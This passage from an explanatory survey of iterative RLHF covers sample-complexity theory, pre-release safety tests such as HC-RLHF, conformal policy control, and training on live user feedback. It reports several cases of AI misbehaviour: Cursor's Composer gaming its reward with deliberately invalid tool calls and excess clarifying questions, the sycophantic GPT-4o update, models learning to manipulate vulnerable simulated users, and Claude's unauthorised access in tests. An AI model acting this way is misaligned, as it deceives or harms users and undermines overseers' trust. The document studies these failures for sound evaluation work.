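With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, there could still be at least a 50% chance of no real progress after about nine billion samples. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same formula gives only about 18 samples, so the obstacle is serious only when the penalty is weak. These values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable with those in ordinary RLHF, because this method weighs $\beta$ against the probability of winning a comparison. The proposed remedy is to sample some responses from a separate policy that deliberately explores.

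Kim and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. On-policy rounds shrink the factor that multiplies $C$, but not $C$ itself, which in the worst case grows exponentially with $R$.

### Designs with two rounds

A developer can avoid the dependence on $C$ by choosing some of the responses deliberately. Kim and colleagues' designed sampler draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. Both the responses to each prompt and the mix of prompts come from G-optimal design, which Qiao and Wang also use.

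The designed half of the first batch varies every feature, so the first update gives a rough estimate in all directions and a policy with good coverage. The half of the second batch that comes from this policy makes the estimate precise for the kinds of responses the target gives. Two rounds are enough, with batches of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$. An older method with explicit exploration, from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, needs about $d\log d$ rounds. With 100 features, its formula gives roughly 650.

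However, the developer has to know the features of every possible response and solve a design problem for every prompt. This is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for all possible texts, and the design may include responses that no available model would write. Kim and colleagues' main experiments do not test the sampler.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, also need only two rounds but sample from ordinary models. People first judge responses from the starting model, and the developer fits a reward model and computes the best policy under the KL penalty. People then judge responses from that policy, and the developer fits the final reward model to both batches. Leaving out factors for the range and complexity of the reward, the two batches together contain about

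$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. Here $D^2$ measures how much more two reward functions can disagree on a single response than they do on average over the starting model's responses. With $D^2=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the batches are 100,000 and 10,000. If coverage multiplied the second term instead of adding a separate one, the total would be 10 million.

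Coverage contributes only an additive term because the first batch only has to reduce the reward error to about $\beta$ for every response. The best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an error of that size changes the weight by a factor of at most about 2.7. The intermediate policy therefore gives every relevant response roughly the probability it has under the best policy, and the second batch can reduce the remaining error.

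The two papers measure error differently. Zhao and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the shortfall in the penalised objective, and this shortfall equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the best policy. Kim and colleagues measure error as a distance between parameters, and they show that the KL divergence is at most the square of that distance. When $\beta=0.1$, a parameter distance of 0.01 therefore means a shortfall of at most 0.00001.

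| Method | Rounds | Comparisons, up to constants and logarithms | What $\varepsilon$ measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offline method | 1 | $C/\varepsilon^2$ | Parameter distance |
| On-policy DPO | $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ | Larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ | Parameter distance |
| Designed sampler | 2 | $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Parameter distance, weighted by the target's features |
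| Two-stage sampling | 2 | $D^2/\beta^2 + 1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | Shortfall in the objective |
| Explicit exploration | $d\log d$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Shortfall in the objective |

### On-policy training of real language models

Kim and colleagues first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In each of five on-policy rounds, the current model wrote two summaries per post, a larger reward model chose the better one, and DPO updated the policy. For comparison, they trained an offline model for five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially, while the offline model stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. But the on-policy model received five times as many labels, so better coverage may explain only part of its advantage.

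They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on general chat. The table shows how often its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. This win rate started at 32.0 per cent, and three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 per cent.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| REBEL | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
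| REBEL with calibration | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

The gains from on-policy DPO shrank from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3. REBEL, which trains on differences in reward, tends to collapse over many rounds because its anchor moves. The calibrated version subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds already built into the policy. It kept improving, as Kim and colleagues predicted, although the final difference was only about one point.

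Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same or rose slightly in the DPO runs. These experiments measured win rates, rewards and test scores, not coverage, so their results are consistent with the theory but don't show that coverage caused the improvement.

### What the theory assumes

The theorem allows for raters who disagree, but not for a consistent bias, because it assumes that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If raters choose longer answers even when these are worse, Kim and colleagues' algorithm converges to the raters' preferences, and good coverage only speeds up the convergence. The number of comparisons also depends on the size of the reward through a factor of $e^{4\beta R}$, which is about 55 when $\beta R = 1$ and about 160,000 when $\beta R = 3$.

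The policy class is another simplification. With fixed, known features, the DPO loss has a single minimum that standard methods can find. A neural network changes its features as it trains, and each round only approximates the best update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows how such errors can accumulate in a related method. It guarantees coverage on a share of prompts of at least

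$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{C_{\text{base}}}}{1-\sqrt{c}}\sum_t \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the actual and the exact update in round $t$, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. With $C_{\text{base}}=100$, $c=0.25$ and a divergence of only 0.00001 per update, the guarantee covers 68 per cent of prompts after five updates and 37 per cent after ten.

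Kim and colleagues also assume that some policy in the class matches the target exactly. If none does, some error will remain no matter how many rounds are run. For example, if the right answer to a medical question depends on the patient's age and no feature records age, the policy cannot learn that distinction from more comparisons.

Matching the target's whole distribution is a demanding goal. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) instead judges a learner only by the response its fitted reward ranks highest. Two reward models that rank the same response first, one by 1 point and the other by 5, are equally good by that standard, but they give very different policies under a KL penalty. Kim and colleagues prefer to compare whole distributions because a policy can earn a high reward even when its responses have lost their variety.

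### Agents that act over many steps

Length alone does not make a response a many-step problem of the kind Huang and colleagues studied. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that when a model writes one token at a time, the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The model can produce the whole response alone. In a conversation, the next state also depends on another person's reply, which the model cannot know in advance.

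The IterPO method keeps the one-step training tools but changes the reward. Engineers deploy a policy, log complete conversations and train a network to predict the final outcome from each response. If a negotiation ends with a deal worth 0.8 three turns after a response, and the discount factor is 0.9 per turn, the training target for that response is $0.9^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$. Engineers then train the policy using these predictions as the reward, without simulating the rest of the conversation.

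Jiang and colleagues tested four rounds of 400 conversations in six negotiation tasks, with another language model as the other party. IterPO had the highest discounted return in five of the six tasks. When two parties divided books, hats and balls, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.52 at the start and 0.58 for a version that treated each turn as a separate problem. When the task was selling second-hand goods, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.55 and 0.54. The method needs a starting policy that already reaches some agreements, because the logs of a policy that nearly always walks away contain almost no reward to learn from.

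For longer tasks, the number of deployments needed may therefore depend on the horizon again. A support agent that has to get a customer through 12 stages, and succeeds at each only 10 per cent of the time, would be like the random learner in the 30-step task. Even a million conversations would contain almost nothing about the stages after the sixth, so a second deployment would have to collect those data. A more reliable starting agent, like the human operator in that task, could cover every stage in one batch.

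This inference has not been proven for language-model agents. Huang and colleagues proved their bound for linear MDPs and learners that start with no data, while Jiang and colleagues proved when an update improves the policy but not how many updates are necessary. The inference is also weaker for an agent that writes code or uses a test website, because engineers can often save the environment partway through a task and start new attempts from there, which they cannot do with a customer.

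## Testing each new language model before release

After each round of alignment training, developers must decide whether the new model should replace the old one. They can have the new model write thousands of responses before any user sees one. But a person or another model has to judge those responses, and developers have to rely on judgments of a few thousand responses to predict how the model will do in millions of later conversations.

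### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful while limiting its average harmfulness but does not guarantee that the finished model stays within the limit.

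1. People compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness labels and a separate cost model from the harmfulness labels. A higher cost means a more harmful response.
2. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
3. The policy trains for high reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost below a limit.
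4. The finished model answers the test prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost.
5. If the bound is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

Training needs the pessimism because it checks the cost over and over on the same prompts and adjusts the policy each time, so the cost on those prompts ends up looking too low. The limit during training is

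$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau,$$

where the two estimates are the mean and standard deviation of the cost, and $\tau$ is the limit. The factor $K$ adds four times the error margin of one training batch and twice the margin of the test set. With a standard deviation of 2, batches of 64, a test set of 400 and 95 per cent confidence, the mean cost in training would have to stay below about −2.0 to satisfy a limit of zero. A candidate that manages this should pass the test easily.

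The test itself uses the ordinary bound from Student's t-test,

$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the mean cost of $n$ test responses, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is about 1.65 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation 2. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model would pass if these were its true values.

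| Test responses | Upper bound | Decision | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.034 | Keep the old model | 41% |
| 400 | −0.035 | Release | 64% |
| 1,000 | −0.096 | Release | 94% |

A model can therefore fail simply because the test was too small. The test guarantees only that a model whose true mean cost is above the limit will pass at most 5 per cent of the time. This guarantee assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for hundreds of responses unless a few have enormous costs.

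A limit on the mean cost also lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. If nine in ten responses have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the mean is −0.8, and the model would pass comfortably with 400 test responses.

### Results for three models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, open models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The cost model rated at least 97 per cent of each model's responses as safe. When HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both produced safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70 per cent of the time with Llama and 92 per cent with Qwen2.5.

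OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared the two Llama versions on 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. The harmlessness result is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, allowing a 10 per cent chance of returning an unsafe model. No run returned one. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models. Thirty runs are also only just enough to support the 10 per cent limit, because a procedure that failed 9.5 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of no failures in 30 runs.

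A harder experiment lowered the cost limit for Llama in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run.

### Releasing part of a new policy

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects a whole model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead calculate how far a service can move from a trusted policy towards a new one. SPIBB also mixes old and new policies, but it is impractical for language models.

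The method starts with a trusted policy $\pi_0$, whose risk the user already accepts, and records of what it did and which actions broke a constraint. It then caps the new policy $\pi$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

A small $\beta$ gives nearly the trusted policy, and a large $\beta$ gives the new policy. In a made-up example, a model answers a medical question in one of three ways. Cautious answers contain a false claim 1 per cent of the time, detailed answers 2 per cent and speculative answers 30 per cent.

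| | Trusted policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 4$ | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 25% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Detailed | 25% | 62.5% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Speculative | 5% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 25% | 40% |
| Answers with a false claim | 2.7% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 13.1% |

If the user accepts a risk of 6 per cent, the best of these choices is $\beta = 2$. The service then keeps every cautious or detailed answer the new model writes but only a quarter of the speculative ones, and has the model write another whenever it discards one. Changing the tolerance requires no retraining, but the service discards 30 per cent of the model's answers.

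The algorithm doesn't know the error rates in the example, so it uses importance sampling to estimate each capped policy's risk from the trusted policy's records. It also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss. It starts close to the trusted policy and raises $\beta$ until the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. It searches in this order because choosing the most ambitious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

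Unlike a KL limit, the cap applies to every response. With $\beta = 2$ in the example, no answer can become more than 2.9 times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the probability of a harmful answer could not rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. However, the ratio between two models' probabilities can be huge for a long response, so a low cap might discard most of what the new model writes.

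The method controls the expected loss $L$, averaged over prompts and over possible sets of records:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the user's tolerance, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one record were different. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the guaranteed limit is 14.5 per cent, not 10. The proof also uses exact weights that require too much computation, so the experiments approximate them. An average risk of 5 per cent could mean a small risk on every prompt or certain failure on one prompt in twenty.

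The experiment closest to alignment in rounds used a language model with only 14 million parameters. The model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which were scored by an artificial function that mimics the design of biological molecules, and it was trained with DPO after each round. Without a cap, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the constraint. Policy control kept the rate near the chosen tolerance. At tolerances above 60 per cent, which are too high for any public chatbot, the model even found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

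In another experiment, a learner chose which data to collect for three prediction tasks. Policy control held violations to the 20 per cent target and sometimes produced more accurate predictions than unrestricted choice. Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method, which only decides which claims in a finished answer to keep, on medical answers written by GPT-3.5. It held the share of false claims at or below the target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. None of the experiments capped the policy of a conversational model.

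### Error rates over many releases

A 5 per cent error rate applies to one test, and a developer who trains in rounds runs many. Suppose 20 candidates in a row are just past the limit, and each faces an independent test that wrongly passes such a model 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The standard correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. With an error rate of 0.25 per cent per test, the chance of any wrong pass in 20 tests is at most 5 per cent. But the model that passed with 400 responses would fail, because its upper bound rises from −0.035 to about +0.08. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would need about 790 responses to pass, compared with about 270 without the correction.

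A developer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can give round $k$ an error rate of $0.05/(k(k+1))$. That is 2.5 per cent in round 1, 0.83 per cent in round 2 and about 0.012 per cent in round 20, and the total across all rounds never exceeds 5 per cent. The model in the example would need about 1,350 responses to pass in round 20, which is a manageable number when a cost model scores them.

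Even with a corrected test, the share of released models that are bad depends on how many bad candidates the developer trains. Suppose the developer runs the uncorrected test, with 400 responses, on 100 candidates. If 90 are like the safe model in the example and 10 are just past the limit, about 58 safe models and 0.5 bad ones pass, so fewer than 1 per cent of releases are bad. If 90 are just past the limit and 10 are safe, about 6.4 safe models and 4.5 bad ones pass, so 41 per cent of releases are bad. A test is therefore a poor substitute for training that usually produces safe candidates.

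Reusing the test prompts causes a different problem. Once engineers have read the answers that made one model fail and trained the next model on similar prompts, the next model's score on the test prompts no longer predicts its score on others. Dividing the error rate by 20 doesn't fix this, because that correction is valid only if nobody used the test data to design the candidates. Using new prompts in every round avoids the problem and, at 790 per round, takes 15,800 prompts over 20 rounds.

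Public benchmarks are difficult to replace each round. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report.

### How many clean trials a rare harm requires

Some failures are serious enough that the mean cost is beside the point and a developer wants to bound how often they happen. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

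$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a thousand trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 failures a day on a service that answers ten million such prompts daily. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. If the developer splits the 5 per cent chance of error evenly across 20 releases, each release needs six million trials without a failure.

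A model can quickly write three million responses, but checking them is harder. If an automatic judge flags one in a thousand harmless responses, people have about 3,000 false alarms to review. If the judge also misses half of the real failures, three million trials with no flagged failures can only support an upper limit of one in 500,000 on the failure rate.

Developers can get by with fewer trials if they test where they expect trouble. Suppose a certain harm can occur only on questions about mixing medicines, and these make up one prompt in a thousand. Three thousand clean trials on such questions put an upper limit of one in a thousand on the failure rate there, and so one in a million on the overall rate. Reaching the same overall limit with randomly drawn prompts would take a thousand times as many trials. The overall limit holds only if the developer is right that the harm can't occur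 elsewhere.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how large such a search can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That scan had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

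All four incidents happened in tests by one outside partner, where Claude was told it was in a simulation but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. The 481 million records covered many kinds of activity, and a failure that is extremely rare across all of them can still be common in one unusual situation, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate.

### Learned judges and unfamiliar users

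HC-RLHF's theorem applies to the cost model's scores rather than to actual harm. The policy has also trained against that cost model, so overoptimisation is a risk here too. If the cost model underrates the new policy's harmfulness by 0.3 on average, a measured mean of −0.2 corresponds to a true mean of +0.1, and using more test responses would make the wrong decision more certain.

The cost model's zero point is another weakness. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push harmful responses towards high costs and harmless ones towards low costs, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out and train only on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human labels equally well, but a language model that had passed might then fail. The labels show which of two responses is worse but not where acceptable responses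 end, so a developer would have to set that point by having people judge individual responses.

People can also check the judge. If they read 500 randomly chosen responses that the cost model labels safe and find nothing harmful, up to 0.6 per cent of such responses could still be harmful, by the same arithmetic as before. This check is useful for common harms. For a limit of one in a million, people would have to read about three million responses, which is the work that the learned judge was supposed to save. Using a different model as judge, such as GPT-4, helps only if it doesn't miss the same harms as the first. A judge also doesn't detect problems that nobody has set it up to look for, as OpenAI discovered with a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

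The guarantees of both methods also assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to evade safeguards. If a model responds harmfully only to manipulative prompts, a fifth of the time, and these make up one test prompt in a thousand, its overall rate of harmful responses is 0.02 per cent. If they make up one in fifty after release, the same model's rate is 0.4 per cent. A developer can reweight the test results to match a new mix of prompts, but reweighting can't account for kinds of prompt that the test didn't include.

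All these calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

In the *Risk Report* from August 2026, Anthropic bases its argument on a series of claims rather than a single statistical bound. For example, it argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities and that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. Judgements like "somewhat unlikely" have no agreed error rate, and there is no formula for combining several of them.

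Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the private version also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

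The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risks of AI systems doing research and development. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review of Anthropic's case on automated R&D, published in February 2026, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

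When models are trained in rounds, the reason for the October verdict matters more than the verdict itself. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, its safety record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

### Internal use before release

A company often uses a new model for its own coding and research before customers can use it. This is already a deployment, since a fixed policy is in use and producing data for the next round. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm at this stage. Only Anthropic itself used the most capable model in its August report, and it considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment the report examines. The company has a separate review before internal deployment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise describes regular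 assessments of a whole company as more promising than assessing each model at its public release.

Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, a policy Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The wait doesn't rule out other internal work, such as safety research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the wait as an experiment and wants a legal speed limit on AI systems improving their successors.

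Fourteen days is long enough for a large automatic test, since three million trials in that time is only about 2.5 a second. If people spent a minute on each response, though, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 450 people working eight hours every day. A fourteen-day test also can't detect harm that takes months to appear.

Critics consider the wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI might reach a critical level of ability after six more generations of Claude. Six waits would add at most 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days per model. That would add about 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Even this longer delay would reduce risk only if the company used the time to look for problems and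 kept the model out of use when it found them.

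## Training language models on live users

Users of a deployed model give feedback on it for free when they keep or delete the code it wrote, press a thumbs-up button, or stop coming back. Some companies train the next model directly on these reactions, so the users who supply the data are also the first to encounter anything the model wrongly learned from it.

### A new coding model every five hours

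Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

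$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. After training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe this cycle:

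1. Programmers work with the current version, which produces billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software converts their responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The candidate goes through automatic tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the candidate.

The cycle takes about five hours, which would allow some 1,750 deployments a year. In live A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response delay by 10.3 per cent. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a click of approval, because the programmer has had time to run it, but an edit with a security flaw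 can also stay if nobody notices the flaw.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

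The other loophole was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Composer learned to do this because part of the reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. This is deliberate, because Tab often cannot predict what the programmer will do next, whereas someone who asks Composer for an edit usually wants one.

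Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward gaming easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real programmers complain, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". Simulated training does produce reward gaming, and Cursor reported unexpected cases in Composer 2.5, which trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. But the argument only works for gaming that annoys users, as both loopholes did, because users have no reason to complain about behavior they enjoy.

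### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

Meta tried training its Meta AI chatbot on feedback from live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. At first, the reward model seemed to predict hearts very well. Across ten chat models that had not been trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests.

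The researchers then trained new models on this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent in a live test, and with three times that weight, by 28 per cent. Because hearts are rare, the 28 per cent rise is roughly three more per 10,000 messages. But the model's tone became visibly more bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. It also learned to end responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

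*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer loop at Meta, which went through 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Meta tested each of the eight post-launch versions on live users for seven days, and seven of the eight raised engagement.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model based on user traffic gave it a win rate of 70.7 per cent against the previous version, but the measure based on internal traffic gave only 43.7 per cent. In the live test, activity per engaged user fell by 2.9 per cent. This is the same overoptimisation seen in simulated rounds. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning of overoptimisation, and considers 60 per cent ideal.

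Nie and colleagues also explain why predicted thumbs-ups make a poor direct reward. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and tend not to give one after a clarifying question, even if it led to a good answer. Meta now uses these predictions only to help choose responses for the model to imitate. But the goal is still engagement, which, like viewing time on a video platform, can rise without people being better off.

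### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when an update made its default model, GPT-4o, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The candidate model then went through several stages of review.

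| Stage | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions | Did not stop the release |
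| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Monitoring after release | User feedback and internal signals | Problem clear within about two days |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive test results.

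The expert testers and the monitoring after release therefore worked, but the testers had no power to block the release. The A/B test and the new reward both measured whether people liked a response at the time, so a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well on both. A larger A/B test would only have made the result look more certain. The offline evaluations could have provided an independent check if one had measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

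The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. But the late-March version it restored was also too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman implied when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

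OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, promised changes to training and system prompts and more guardrails for honesty. The later account changed the release process itself:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the deployment process.
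- Spot checks by experts get more weight in the decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it gives the testers' doubts the power they lacked in April. Volunteers help less with this fault because they may like flattery as much as the people in the A/B test did.

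Some harms would be hard to see in any short test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases were not specific to HH, which was in use for only a few days. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it gives reason to doubt that users returning daily is a sign of success.

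An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, about 20 people in a random sample of 1,000 users would see the manipulation, and an expert tester who didn't resemble the vulnerable users might never see it.

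### Frequent releases or few

Cursor argues for frequent releases because policy-gradient methods, including the REINFORCE algorithm behind YouTube's recommender, assume that the current policy produced the data. This stops being true after a single update, and importance weights are too noisy to correct for it when responses are long. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data makes a behaviour more likely to keep growing after it stops helping. They also value training on real users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

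Meta's results suggest that fresh data helps. When Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, the one that used prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6 per cent more activity per engaged user than the one that used prompts from earlier versions. Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to mid-November 2024 matched annotators' choices in 54.6 per cent of comparisons in the late December batch of interactive chats, barely better than chance. A reward model that included the December data reached 66.9 per cent.

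However, Meta released a new version about once a month, so these results are evidence against using data that are weeks or months old. They don't show that five hours is better than a day, and Cursor hasn't published a comparison of the two.

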